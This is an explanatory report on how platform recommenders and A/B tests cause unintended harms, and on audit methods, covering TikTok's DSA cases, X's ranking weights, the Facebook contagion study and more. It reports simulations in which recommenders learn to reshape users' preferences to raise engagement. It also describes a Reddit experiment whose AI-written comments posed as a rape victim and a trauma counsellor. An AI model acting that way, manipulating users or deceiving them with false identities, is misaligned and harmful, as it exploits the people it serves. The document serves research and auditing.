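# Unintended societal harms from platform recommendation and experimentation systems, and how audits detect them

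## What counts as an unintended harm, and what an audit is

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the posts, videos or ads each user of an online platform sees. Platforms constantly revise this software and try out the revisions in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of the product and compare the outcomes. Both recommender systems and A/B tests can harm people even when they work as designed. An audit is a systematic test or review of a system to find out whether it causes a stated harm or breaks a stated rule.

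*TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people* (Amnesty International, 2025) describes a small test in France that illustrates an unintended harm. Researchers opened three TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13 and scrolled through the "For You" feed, the app's personalised stream of short videos. Sad videos appeared within five minutes, before the accounts had signalled any preference. The researchers let those videos play and swiped past the others, according to Northeastern Global News. Within 15 to 20 minutes, almost everything in all three feeds concerned mental health, and up to half of it was depressive. This happened without an attack on TikTok or a component failure, because the recommender was doing its job of supplying more of what the accounts had watched.

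In November 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that this behaviour puts TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act (DSA) (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). This EU law requires the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors and health, and to undergo an independent audit every year. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission alleges TikTok neither adequately assessed how the design of its recommender produces the risk nor took effective measures against it. TikTok can still contest the evidence.

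### Harm without a fault

Security engineers have a fairly clear idea of what a flaw is, and the TikTok case does not fit it. A messaging app has a code vulnerability if, for example, it doesn't check who is requesting a message, so any user can read anyone else's messages by changing a number in a web address. The designers wanted messages to be private, a single request demonstrates the failure, and an engineer can add the missing check and confirm that the app now does what everyone wanted. In a malicious intrusion, someone uses such a flaw, or a stolen password, to do what the owner never allowed.

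The unintended harms discussed here occur while the system works as specified. No single output is at fault, and the harm is visible only across many users or over time. Engineers cannot patch the system back to a known correct state because it never had one.

The Commission's investigators seem to have built their case around harm that builds up over many videos. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that they deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. One of the trends they cited was "what I eat in a day". Officials said that such videos could look harmless in isolation but did damage through repetition. TikTok had made much the same point five years earlier in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021), which described content that may be "fine as a single video but problematic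 if viewed in clusters".

There is no patch for a feed with too many sad videos because someone would first have to specify how many in an hour is too many. A number that suits an adult who likes melancholy songs may be quite wrong for a teenager in a crisis, and the recommender can only roughly estimate which of the two is watching. TikTok can mix other material into the feed, but somebody has to choose how much, and any amount is a compromise between what a user appears to want and what might hurt them.

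AI companies have run into a similar difficulty with language models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, quotes OpenAI's view that model security issues are a poor fit for bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, because the issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". An older paper, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), suggested that a company might pay for a report even when no fix is ready, because accurate documentation of a problem is valuable in itself. The same reasoning supports auditing a recommender before anyone knows how to fix the problems an audit might find.

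A harm is unintended if the designers were not aiming for it, even if they knew about it. TikTok described the clustering problem publicly in 2021, and according to Martin, the Commission said that the company's own risk assessments had identified some of the issues. A company that knows about an unintended harm for years and leaves it in place may well be blameworthy.

Romania's presidential election of November 2024 is a borderline case of unintended harm. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed an operation that artificially promoted content on TikTok. Brussels Signal's *French watchdog warns against Romanian style digital interference* (2025) adds the French authorities' account of the technique, in which more than 100 recruited influencers were followed by coordinated comments apparently meant to trigger the recommender in favour of the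 candidate Călin Georgescu. An attacker intended the harm, but on this account did not break into any system and only supplied engagement (recorded actions such as likes, comments and watch time), to which the recommender responds by design. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round, and in October 2026 the European Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

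### Who bears the harm

Some of these harms fall on a single user. The sad feed is an example if it darkens the viewer's mood, and so is compulsive use. In February 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender, and said that the company had not adequately assessed how such features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

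Other harms occur when one group is treated worse than another. Suppose a job advertisement reaches mostly men, although the employer set no such limit. A woman who never sees it doesn't know to complain, because she sees only her own feed. Detecting the harm requires someone to compare how often the advertisement was shown to men and to women.

Harms to a society through public opinion or elections affect even people who never open the app, and they are the hardest to attribute to a recommender. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, use polarisation as their example. The research they review suggests that commentators had greatly overestimated "filter bubbles", a popular explanation for polarisation in which algorithms feed people ever more uniform content. Contact with opposing views may even be what polarises people. If so, an auditor could know exactly what a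 feed contained and still not know whether it made its readers more or less polarised.

This is why auditors separate exposure, meaning what a user sees, from the effect it has on that user. Amnesty's test accounts documented exposure adequately, but no real 13-year-old was using them, so they could not measure whether the content made anyone sadder. Meßmer and Degeling point out more generally that proving some content spread on a platform does not prove that it caused anything outside the platform.

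### Inside a recommender and an A/B test

People often say "the algorithm" to refer to a platform's many recommendation algorithms. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six features on YouTube that recommend something, including the homepage, autoplay and the search interface, each with its own development team and objectives. Within any one of these features, several algorithms work in stages, each passing material to the next.

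The system begins by gathering candidates. YouTube's developers describe using several methods in parallel to retrieve a few hundred videos from a huge stock. One method finds videos on the same topic as the current one, and another finds videos that people have often watched together with it. A new video is a problem at this stage because nobody has reacted to it yet, so TikTok shows it to a small number of users and records what they do.

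The system then predicts how likely the user is to watch, like or share each candidate, and combines these predictions into a ranking score. It also removes content that breaks the law or the platform's rules. The timing of this step varies, and Meßmer and Degeling put automated moderation first, before the search for candidates. Finally, the system arranges the remaining candidates into a feed, where it can apply rules about their sequence. For instance, TikTok said in 2021 that it would not recommend two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound. The platform records which videos the user watches and skips, and this record helps determine the next batch.

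When a user has watched sad videos, the gathering stage finds more like them. These score highly because the user watched the earlier ones, and the filter lets them through because each one is permitted. Assembly is the only stage where the system has an obvious chance to treat the videos as a series, and TikTok said it was testing ways to break up such series.

Companies test changes to their platforms with A/B tests, which have three parts that each matter for harm. The first is random assignment, which puts users into groups by chance. Because this makes the groups alike on average, any later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce must come from the change under test. The second is the metric, the quantity the company compares between groups, such as minutes of use per day. The third is the decision to release the change to everybody, drop it, or keep testing.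 If the metric leaves out a harm, that harm cannot influence the decision, however large it is.

Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026), drawing on an internal document obtained by Bloomberg, reports that TikTok tested a safeguard against repetitive content by placing about 15 million users in a control group, which stayed on the default recommender without the safeguard. Two US senators allege that the test was meant to measure whether protecting users would hurt TikTok's finances. Whether or not they are right, the assignment itself raises a problem, because users in the control group go without a safety feature.

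### What an audit is, and who carries it out

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit in general terms as a structured, objective and documented way of gathering evidence and judging whether specific criteria are met. Such criteria are hard to set for a recommender because a harm like "harm to mental well-being" cannot be tested as stated. Meßmer and Degeling therefore propose that auditors first write a risk scenario. It names the person affected (a young adult in a personal crisis), the harm (excessive exposure to content about self-harm), the part of the platform involved (the recommender behind a timeline) and the wider consequence (more mental health crises among young adults). The auditor can then start to decide what to measure.

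The idea of auditing algorithms came from the study of discrimination. Social scientists had long run field experiments in which, for example, they sent employers pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's apparent race. *Auditing Algorithms* (Christian Sandvig and colleagues, 2014) extended this approach to internet platforms. The term "audit" has since spread well beyond discrimination, as *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

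The word "audit" also has a second meaning, which comes from accounting. A compliance audit checks whether a company meets its legal duties, largely by inspecting documents, interviewing staff and watching procedures. Solarova and colleagues use "algorithmic auditing" to mean giving the system inputs and observing what comes out. The two can overlap, but a company with excellent paperwork could pass a compliance audit even if its feed is harmful.

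Who does the auditing largely settles what they can see:

- The company itself can look at everything: code, internal documents, records of what users did and the results of its A/B tests. The risk assessments that the DSA demands are audits of this sort. The obvious worry is independence, since the company is marking its own work.
- A paid auditor is an outside firm that the platform hires, as the DSA requires every year. It may see internal documents and data that other outsiders cannot, but it depends on its client for its fee. In 2023 Meßmer and Degeling expected such firms mainly to check that a risk assessment existed, and to pay less attention to whether it was any good.
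- An outsider has no contract with the platform. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups usually work with what any user can see, though the DSA lets vetted researchers request more. Regulators are outsiders too, with legal powers to demand data.

Researchers often call these first-, second- and third-party audits, but they do not apply the terms consistently. Meßmer and Degeling classify the paid DSA auditor as second-party, while Panigutti and colleagues call it third-party.

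How much access an outside auditor needs probably depends on the question. Amnesty's researchers used three accounts. The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Yet one official told reporters, according to Martin, that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for a question about what a feed delivers, but much less so for one about why the company designed it that way or what its own experiments had found.

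### The main methods

The usual list of audit methods comes from *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a survey for regulators by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The survey lists six methods, drawn from the work of Sandvig and colleagues and a later review by Jack Bandy.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it is good for | Main weakness |
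|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the source code or a plain description of it | Finding out what the system optimises for | Codebases are huge, and code reveals little about outcomes |
| User survey | Asks users about their experience | A rough picture of problems to investigate further | Memory is unreliable, and causes are hard to establish |
| Scraping audit | Collects data from the platform's pages with a program | Describing content and comparing results for different terms or groups | Small changes to a page can break the program |
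| API audit | Requests data through an interface that the platform provides for programs | The same, with less effort | The platform may not offer the data the auditor needs |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs automated accounts that imitate users | Seeing what a given type of user might encounter | Imitated users are at best a proxy for real ones |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Has real users record what they see, often with a browser extension | Observing what actual people encounter | Each platform needs its own tool, and in 2021 these tools worked only on desktop computers |

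Data donation is closely related to the crowd-sourced audit. Users give researchers a copy of their own platform records, which can cover what they do on their phones.

The list sorts audits by how the auditor gets the data. Panigutti and colleagues think this made sense while outsiders had little access to platforms' data, but they now prefer to sort audits by purpose: uncovering an unknown risk, working out how an algorithm behaves, examining the design of the interface, or measuring how much the algorithm contributes to a risk. One investigation can serve several of these purposes in turn. Amnesty's three hand-operated accounts could show that a problem existed, but gave little indication of its size. Amnesty International and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute then ran experiments with automated accounts, varying how many sad videos each had watched. They found that a history of watching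 sad videos more than doubled the share of sad or depressive videos among the recommendations. These experiments come closer to measuring the size of the problem, though they still measure only exposure to such videos.

The most direct way to measure a feed's effect on people is to randomly assign real people to different feeds and then check how they are doing. None of the six methods does this. Platforms can run such experiments whenever they like, since A/B tests already assign users at random. Outsiders need either the platform's cooperation or a way to alter the feed from the user's side, such as a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them.

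## How ranking by predicted engagement can cause harm

A recommender can do harm even if it predicts exactly how likely each user is to like, share or reply to every post. Someone at the platform still has to decide how much each of those actions counts in the ranking, and people often react to posts they would rather not have seen.

### The ranking score

On most large platforms the ranking score is some version of a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, one for each action a user might take:

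score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight the platform gives to likes. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top of the feed.

In spring 2023, Twitter (now X) published the weights its ranking algorithm gave to different kinds of predicted engagement. Arvind Narayanan noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that no major social media platform had done this before. The weights listed by Social Media Today included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

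Those numbers are out of date. Platforms adjust such weights often. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that the 2025 version of X's public code left them out, and X released new code again in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The form of the calculation has changed less. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the newer code, describes about sixty predictions, each multiplied by its own weight and then added together.

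The old ratio still shows how much depends on the weights. Take two posts, count a like as 1 and a reply as 27, and ignore every other action:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154 |
| Post B | 4% | 1% | 0.04 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.31 |

Post B scores much higher than Post A, although fewer than half as many people would like it. Nearly all of Post B's score comes from the 1% of readers who would reply. Post A would rank higher only if the platform valued a reply at less than 7.5 likes, and more accurate predictions would not change that.

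The formula also has no term for why somebody replies, so an insult counts the same as a congratulation. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that attract attention by making people angry, 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). X had since boosted the predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

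However, the 2023 formula also counted predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", heavily against a tweet, so users could limit unwanted tweets by giving that feedback. Doubling a tweet's score also does not necessarily double its audience. Narayanan points out that scores affect reach only through a long interaction between users and the algorithm, so an auditor cannot determine from the weights alone how far hostile posts travel.

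### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Angry posts may get more likes and replies because people choose to follow angry accounts, so counting engagement doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) describes an audit designed to separate that effect from users' choices about whom to follow.

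In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. This chronological feed depends on whom a user follows but not on the ranking, so if the first set has more angry tweets than the second, the difference is amplification by the recommender.

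Participants then rated all the tweets, about twenty each, in random order. They judged what emotions the author was expressing and reported their own. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether the author was hostile to political opponents, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each political side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

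The table shows some of the differences Milli and colleagues found, measured in standard deviations of each outcome in the chronological feed. Psychologists commonly treat 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
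| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The anger figures and the last two rows stand out. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet participants only barely preferred the engagement ranking's selection to the chronological one overall, and they liked its political selection less. In economic terms, the ranking served their revealed preferences (those inferred from behaviour) better than their stated preferences (those they report when asked).

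Readers reported slightly more happiness under the ranking, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The team had predicted that they would be happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to choose rankings that bring users back, and people presumably return to what cheers them up.

Participants were younger and more Democratic (56% against 43%) than the Twitter users in a national election survey. They also rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of what they see on Twitter. A more basic limit is that they reacted to individual tweets in one sitting, so the audit cannot show whether any ill feeling lasted. The recommender also influences the chronological feed, because people follow accounts it has shown them and users may learn to write what it ranks highly. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, and the comparison would then understate the recommender's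 total influence.

### Why not simply ask users?

Platforms could instead rank by what people say they want, but economists have traditionally been wary of stated preferences because they may not predict behaviour and respondents may give the answer they think the researcher wants. For example, someone who says they want sober policy analysis may just be embarrassed to admit they prefer something else.

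An experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* gives some reason to take such answers seriously. Its recommenders targeted either what people actually wanted to read or what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind of recommendation and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If people stated ideals only for show, it would be hard to explain why following those ideals left them feeling better off. Sceptics can reply that feeling better off is also a survey answer, though willingness to pay is at least a little closer to behaviour.

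Ranking by stated preferences can also have side effects. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by scoring each tweet 1 if the participant wanted such tweets, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want them, then keeping the ten highest-scoring tweets. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

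This result may partly reflect the simulation's small pool of about twenty tweets per person. The engagement ranking had picked half of them, and civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

Asking users about one post at a time also misses what they want from the feed as a whole. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants thought about their entire feeds and weighed things such as the balance of perspectives. A user could want to see each of ten posts about a war, but not all ten in a row.

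Platforms already combine engagement data with survey answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict how a user would answer a question such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the prediction in ranking. The ranking treats the predicted answer as one more probability, with its own weight. Survey answers are harder to predict than clicks because they are rarer, and engagement still has the most influence on the ranking.

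In a newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) focused on values instead of individual posts. In autumn 2024, they compared what 715 American users of X said they cared about, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that a language model detected in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' values (−0.15). This negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

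*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation, rather than a negative one, between platform rankings and feeds that users had configured to reflect their chosen values. It is therefore safer to conclude only that engagement ranking does not track what people say they value.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Their participants liked and reposted things that agreed with their values, but replied much more indiscriminately, and Democrats on average replied to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but the ranking may have weighted them heavily. If so, a user who argues with an objectionable post would see more posts like it and have more occasions to argue. This is plausible and fits Bier's account, but the engagement data came from only 149 participants, and the researchers have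 not yet tested the mechanism causally.

### The feedback loop

The suspected spiral of arguments is an example of a more general feedback loop. A recommender learns from how users respond to its own earlier selections, since they can watch only what the feed offers them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, stress that this loop can also keep a category from being shown. If the system underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them celebrity content and so collects little evidence that the estimate was wrong.

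Some arithmetic shows how a mild preference can grow into a dominant one. Suppose that 5% of a user's feed consists of sad videos, and that the user watches them 1.3 times as long as other videos. At each update the platform gives sad videos a share of the feed equal to their share of the user's watch time. If s is the current share, the next one is

1.3s ÷ (1.3s + 1 − s)

The first update raises the share from 5% to 6.4%, a change too small to notice. But every update multiplies the ratio of sad videos to all others by 1.3, so the share reaches about 16% after five updates, 42% after ten and 91% after twenty, even though the user's taste has not changed. With a factor of 1.1, the share after ten updates would be only 12%, so the outcome is very sensitive to small differences in behaviour. Amnesty's test accounts swiped past everything except sad videos, so their factor was far higher than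 1.3, and their feeds changed within minutes.

This is an illustration, not a model of any real platform. It leaves out both boredom, which would lower the ratio as sad videos pile up, and rules that force variety into a feed. It assumes that every small signal leads to an update, whereas Luo and colleagues argue that weak signals may change nothing if updates are costly. It also treats users as passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting.

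Some omissions make the illustration too alarming, but its assumption of proportional sharing makes the feed change more slowly than it might in practice. If a feed ranked videos strictly by expected watch time and had enough sad ones available, it would fill up with them at the first update.

### Systems that gain by changing the user

The arithmetic also held the user's taste fixed. A body of mostly theoretical work asks what happens if the feed can alter it.

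Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. Its score can improve because it makes better predictions, or because its users become easier to predict, either as their interests change or as the unpredictable ones leave. The second case is an auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. The developers presumably wanted better predictions, but a measure of accuracy doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

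How far ahead a recommender optimises can greatly affect what it shows. Suppose a user watches five minutes of varied videos a day. If shown conspiracy videos instead, the user would watch only three minutes a day for the first two days, but would then develop a taste for them and watch eight minutes a day. A recommender that maximises today's watch time would keep showing varied videos. One that maximises watch time over ten days would show conspiracy videos, because the total would be 70 minutes instead of 50. It needs no concept of conspiracy or persuasion to do this, only enough data to learn which sequences of videos increase total watch time.

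Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item as another list, x_t. Engagement with an item was the product of the two, which is high when the item fits the user's preferences. A short-sighted recommender maximised engagement at the next step, and a long-horizon one maximised total engagement over many steps. Because the items on offer influenced the user's next preferences, the long-horizon recommender could increase total engagement by changing preferences as well as by matching them.

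The long-horizon recommender increased engagement by moving the simulated users away from their starting preferences and into one narrow region. Total engagement was 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted recommender, which also shifted users' preferences but less. The team then valued the same items by the users' starting preferences. On that measure, the long-horizon system scored −0.08, meaning its recommendations had almost no net value to the original users, while the short-sighted system scored 1.99.

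The team also tried to remedy this by penalising the system for moving users away from "safe" paths. They counted a path as safe if users kept their original preferences or drifted as they would with a recommender that picks at random. The penalised long-horizon system lost some engagement, falling to 5.28, but scored 6.21 when judged by users' original preferences.

Whether to judge by a person's earlier or later preferences is debatable, since people often change for good reasons. Someone who has learned to love opera, for example, need not defer to their earlier view that it was tedious. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this difficulty by letting the same event earn different rewards under a person's earlier and later preferences. Which preferences count then has to be decided outside the model.

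Krueger and colleagues showed that making recommenders short-sighted, a possible safeguard, is harder than it sounds. In their simple game, cooperating lowers a learning algorithm's score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. Algorithms that counted only the current round learned not to cooperate, as intended. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting algorithms cooperated, although the reward was unchanged, because selection favoured copies whose earlier cooperation had raised their later scores. In a toy news recommender, the same selection procedure made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and by more. Rotating the copies among different environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, solved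 the problem in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

Platforms do something similar when they repeatedly retrain and adjust their systems and keep the versions that perform best. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this process could push even short-sighted recommenders towards strategies that work by changing users over the long term.

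All of this evidence comes from simulated users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that a standard learning algorithm learned to shift users' preferences, but the researchers had written the rules for how those preferences changed. Krueger and colleagues state that they designed their news environment so that users would change, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose a setting in which shifting preferences would increase the recommender's reward. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find such strategies where they exist, but they cannot show whether real people are that malleable or whether any deployed recommender has found a way to exploit it.

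When someone watches more and more of one thing, platform data may not easily show whether the feed created the taste or uncovered it. Luo and colleagues argue that a sleep-reminder campaign unexpectedly increased late-night use because the recommender had uncovered an existing taste for celebrity videos.

### Manipulation and intent

If a recommender changed its users in order to hold their attention, many people would call it manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish four possible criteria for manipulation: incentive (training rewards the influence), intent, covertness (the person is unaware of the influence), and harm.

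Intent is the criterion for manipulation that is hardest to apply to software. The researchers say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and does not excuse its designers. The argument for requiring intent is that accidents would otherwise count as manipulation. A recommender that tries out posts at random might happen to show one that covertly harms a user and raises engagement, and "manipulation" seems too strong a word for that. The argument against requiring it is that nobody agrees on how to measure intent in an algorithm. One leading proposal requires knowing the system's goals and its model of the world, which many recommenders do not represent in any form that an auditor could read.

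The other conditions are contested too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, because a person who knowingly accepts influence has been persuaded rather than manipulated. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a counterexample, since they can be obvious and still manipulative. If the harm condition were dropped, all deliberate influence would count as manipulation, including that of a program that chooses maths exercises to change what pupils believe about maths.

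Whether a recommender can intend to manipulate people matters legally because the EU's AI Act restricts techniques that are "purposefully" manipulative. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes several tests that don't require proving that the system itself has intentions. A court could consider the designers' intentions, the product's purpose, or, as in negligence law, which effects were foreseeable. Foreseeability seems the most workable test for recommenders, because an auditor can show that a feed harms people without proving anyone's intent, and a company's own A/B tests may show what it had reason to expect.

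## How A/B testing can harm users

A/B tests can expose a harmful change before a company releases it, but they can also do harm. The version under test can hurt the people who receive it, even if the company later drops it. A company may also release a harmful change to everybody because of the results of a test that hurt hardly anyone.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known dispute over the treatment of people in an A/B test concerns Facebook. For a week in January 2012, the company secretly altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between friends online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results more than two years later in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

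Facebook ran two experiments in parallel, one withholding some friends' posts that contained positive words from users' feeds and the other withholding some that contained negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software left out each such post with a probability of between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID. A withheld post could still appear on a later visit, and it remained on the friend's own page.

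Losing posts might change people's behaviour regardless of the posts' content, so each experiment had a control group that lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%. An appropriate control for a user who lost 10% of positive posts was therefore someone who lost 4.68% of all posts, and for a user who lost 10% of negative posts, someone who lost 2.24%.

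The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own status updates. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with the standardized effect (d), measured in standard deviations, in brackets.

| Posts withheld | Positive words, as a share of all words | Negative words, as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

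Even the largest of these effects is a tenth of the size that psychologists call small. A drop of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word in every thousand, or in about 25 status updates of average length. People also wrote 3.3% less when Facebook withheld positive posts and 0.3% less when it withheld negative ones.

Word counts are a weak measure of mood. The software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word from a list, so "I am not happy" would count as positive. The correlations that Kramer and colleagues cite between such counts and people's own reports of well-being, or physiological measures, are thin support for reading a change of one word in a thousand as a change of mood. Someone whose feed is full of bad news may hold back a joke out of tact without feeling any sadder. Tact could also explain why users who saw fewer negative posts wrote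 more positive words and fewer negative ones, a pattern that the researchers argue mere imitation cannot explain. The analysis also left out anyone who posted nothing that week, and these users might include the people most affected by the change to their feeds.

The experiment is therefore poor evidence either that Facebook made its users sad or that nobody was harmed. A tiny average effect could hide a few people who reacted badly, and the team did not measure distress directly. The only inclusion condition stated in the paper was viewing Facebook in English, so the sample may well have included people who were already depressed.

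### Did the users consent?

Kramer and colleagues wrote that every user had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account, and that this was informed consent. A month after publication, the journal attached a warning to the paper, titled *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it, Verma defended the decision to publish but worried that Facebook's methods "were not fully consistent" with the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

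Those principles come from the Common Rule, the US federal policy for the protection of people in research. The journal expects its authors to follow it, but Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so. Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University, whose review board for research on people decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The Common Rule also did not stop the academics from using data that the company had collected. Because a company had run the experiment, the study could appear in a leading journal without the review that a university would almost certainly have needed.

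Users gave only weak consent by accepting the policy. Few people read such documents, and even a careful reader would not have learned that Facebook might hide friends' good news for a week. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that study participants provide a service, so researchers owe them information about the risks even when the risks are low.

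One serious defense of A/B tests is that it seems perverse to require users' consent only when a company checks how a change affects them. Facebook's feed already left out many friends' posts, and the company kept changing how it chose which to show. If it had simply decided to show everyone fewer cheerful posts, no review board would have taken an interest. Yet the change would have reached far more people than a test does, and without a control group nobody could have worked out how it affected them.

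This reply is strongest when a company really doesn't know which version is better for users, which medical ethicists call equipoise. Facebook's case is better by that standard than it first looks, because some researchers thought that friends' happiness cheers people up, while others suspected that it depresses them by comparison. TikTok's decision to leave about 15 million users without a safeguard against repetitive content is harder to defend if the company already had good reason to think the safeguard worked.

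A company could also recruit volunteers, so it need not choose between testing on unwitting users and launching untested, as the reply assumes. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and people who know a study's purpose may behave differently. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* describes a compromise used in misinformation research, in which participants agree to join a study of, say, news consumption in general and learn its exact purpose afterwards. Facebook did not do this, and according to Swissinfo it later admitted that it had conducted the study in the wrong way.

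### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Unlike Facebook, which experimented on its own product, a team linked to the University of Zurich experimented on another company's. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The forum's rules forbade AI-generated comments, and the team didn't tell the moderators or the posters what it was doing.

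*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the anonymous researchers' draft, describes how the system worked. It randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply:

- Generic replies drew only on the text of the post.
- Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-style replies came from a model that the team had trained on comments that had previously won deltas.

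For each post, the system wrote 16 draft replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a delay so that the reply would not arrive suspiciously fast. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, but this check did not exclude false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the forum's moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The technology site The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments and said the team had falsely told the AI models in its instructions that users had consented.

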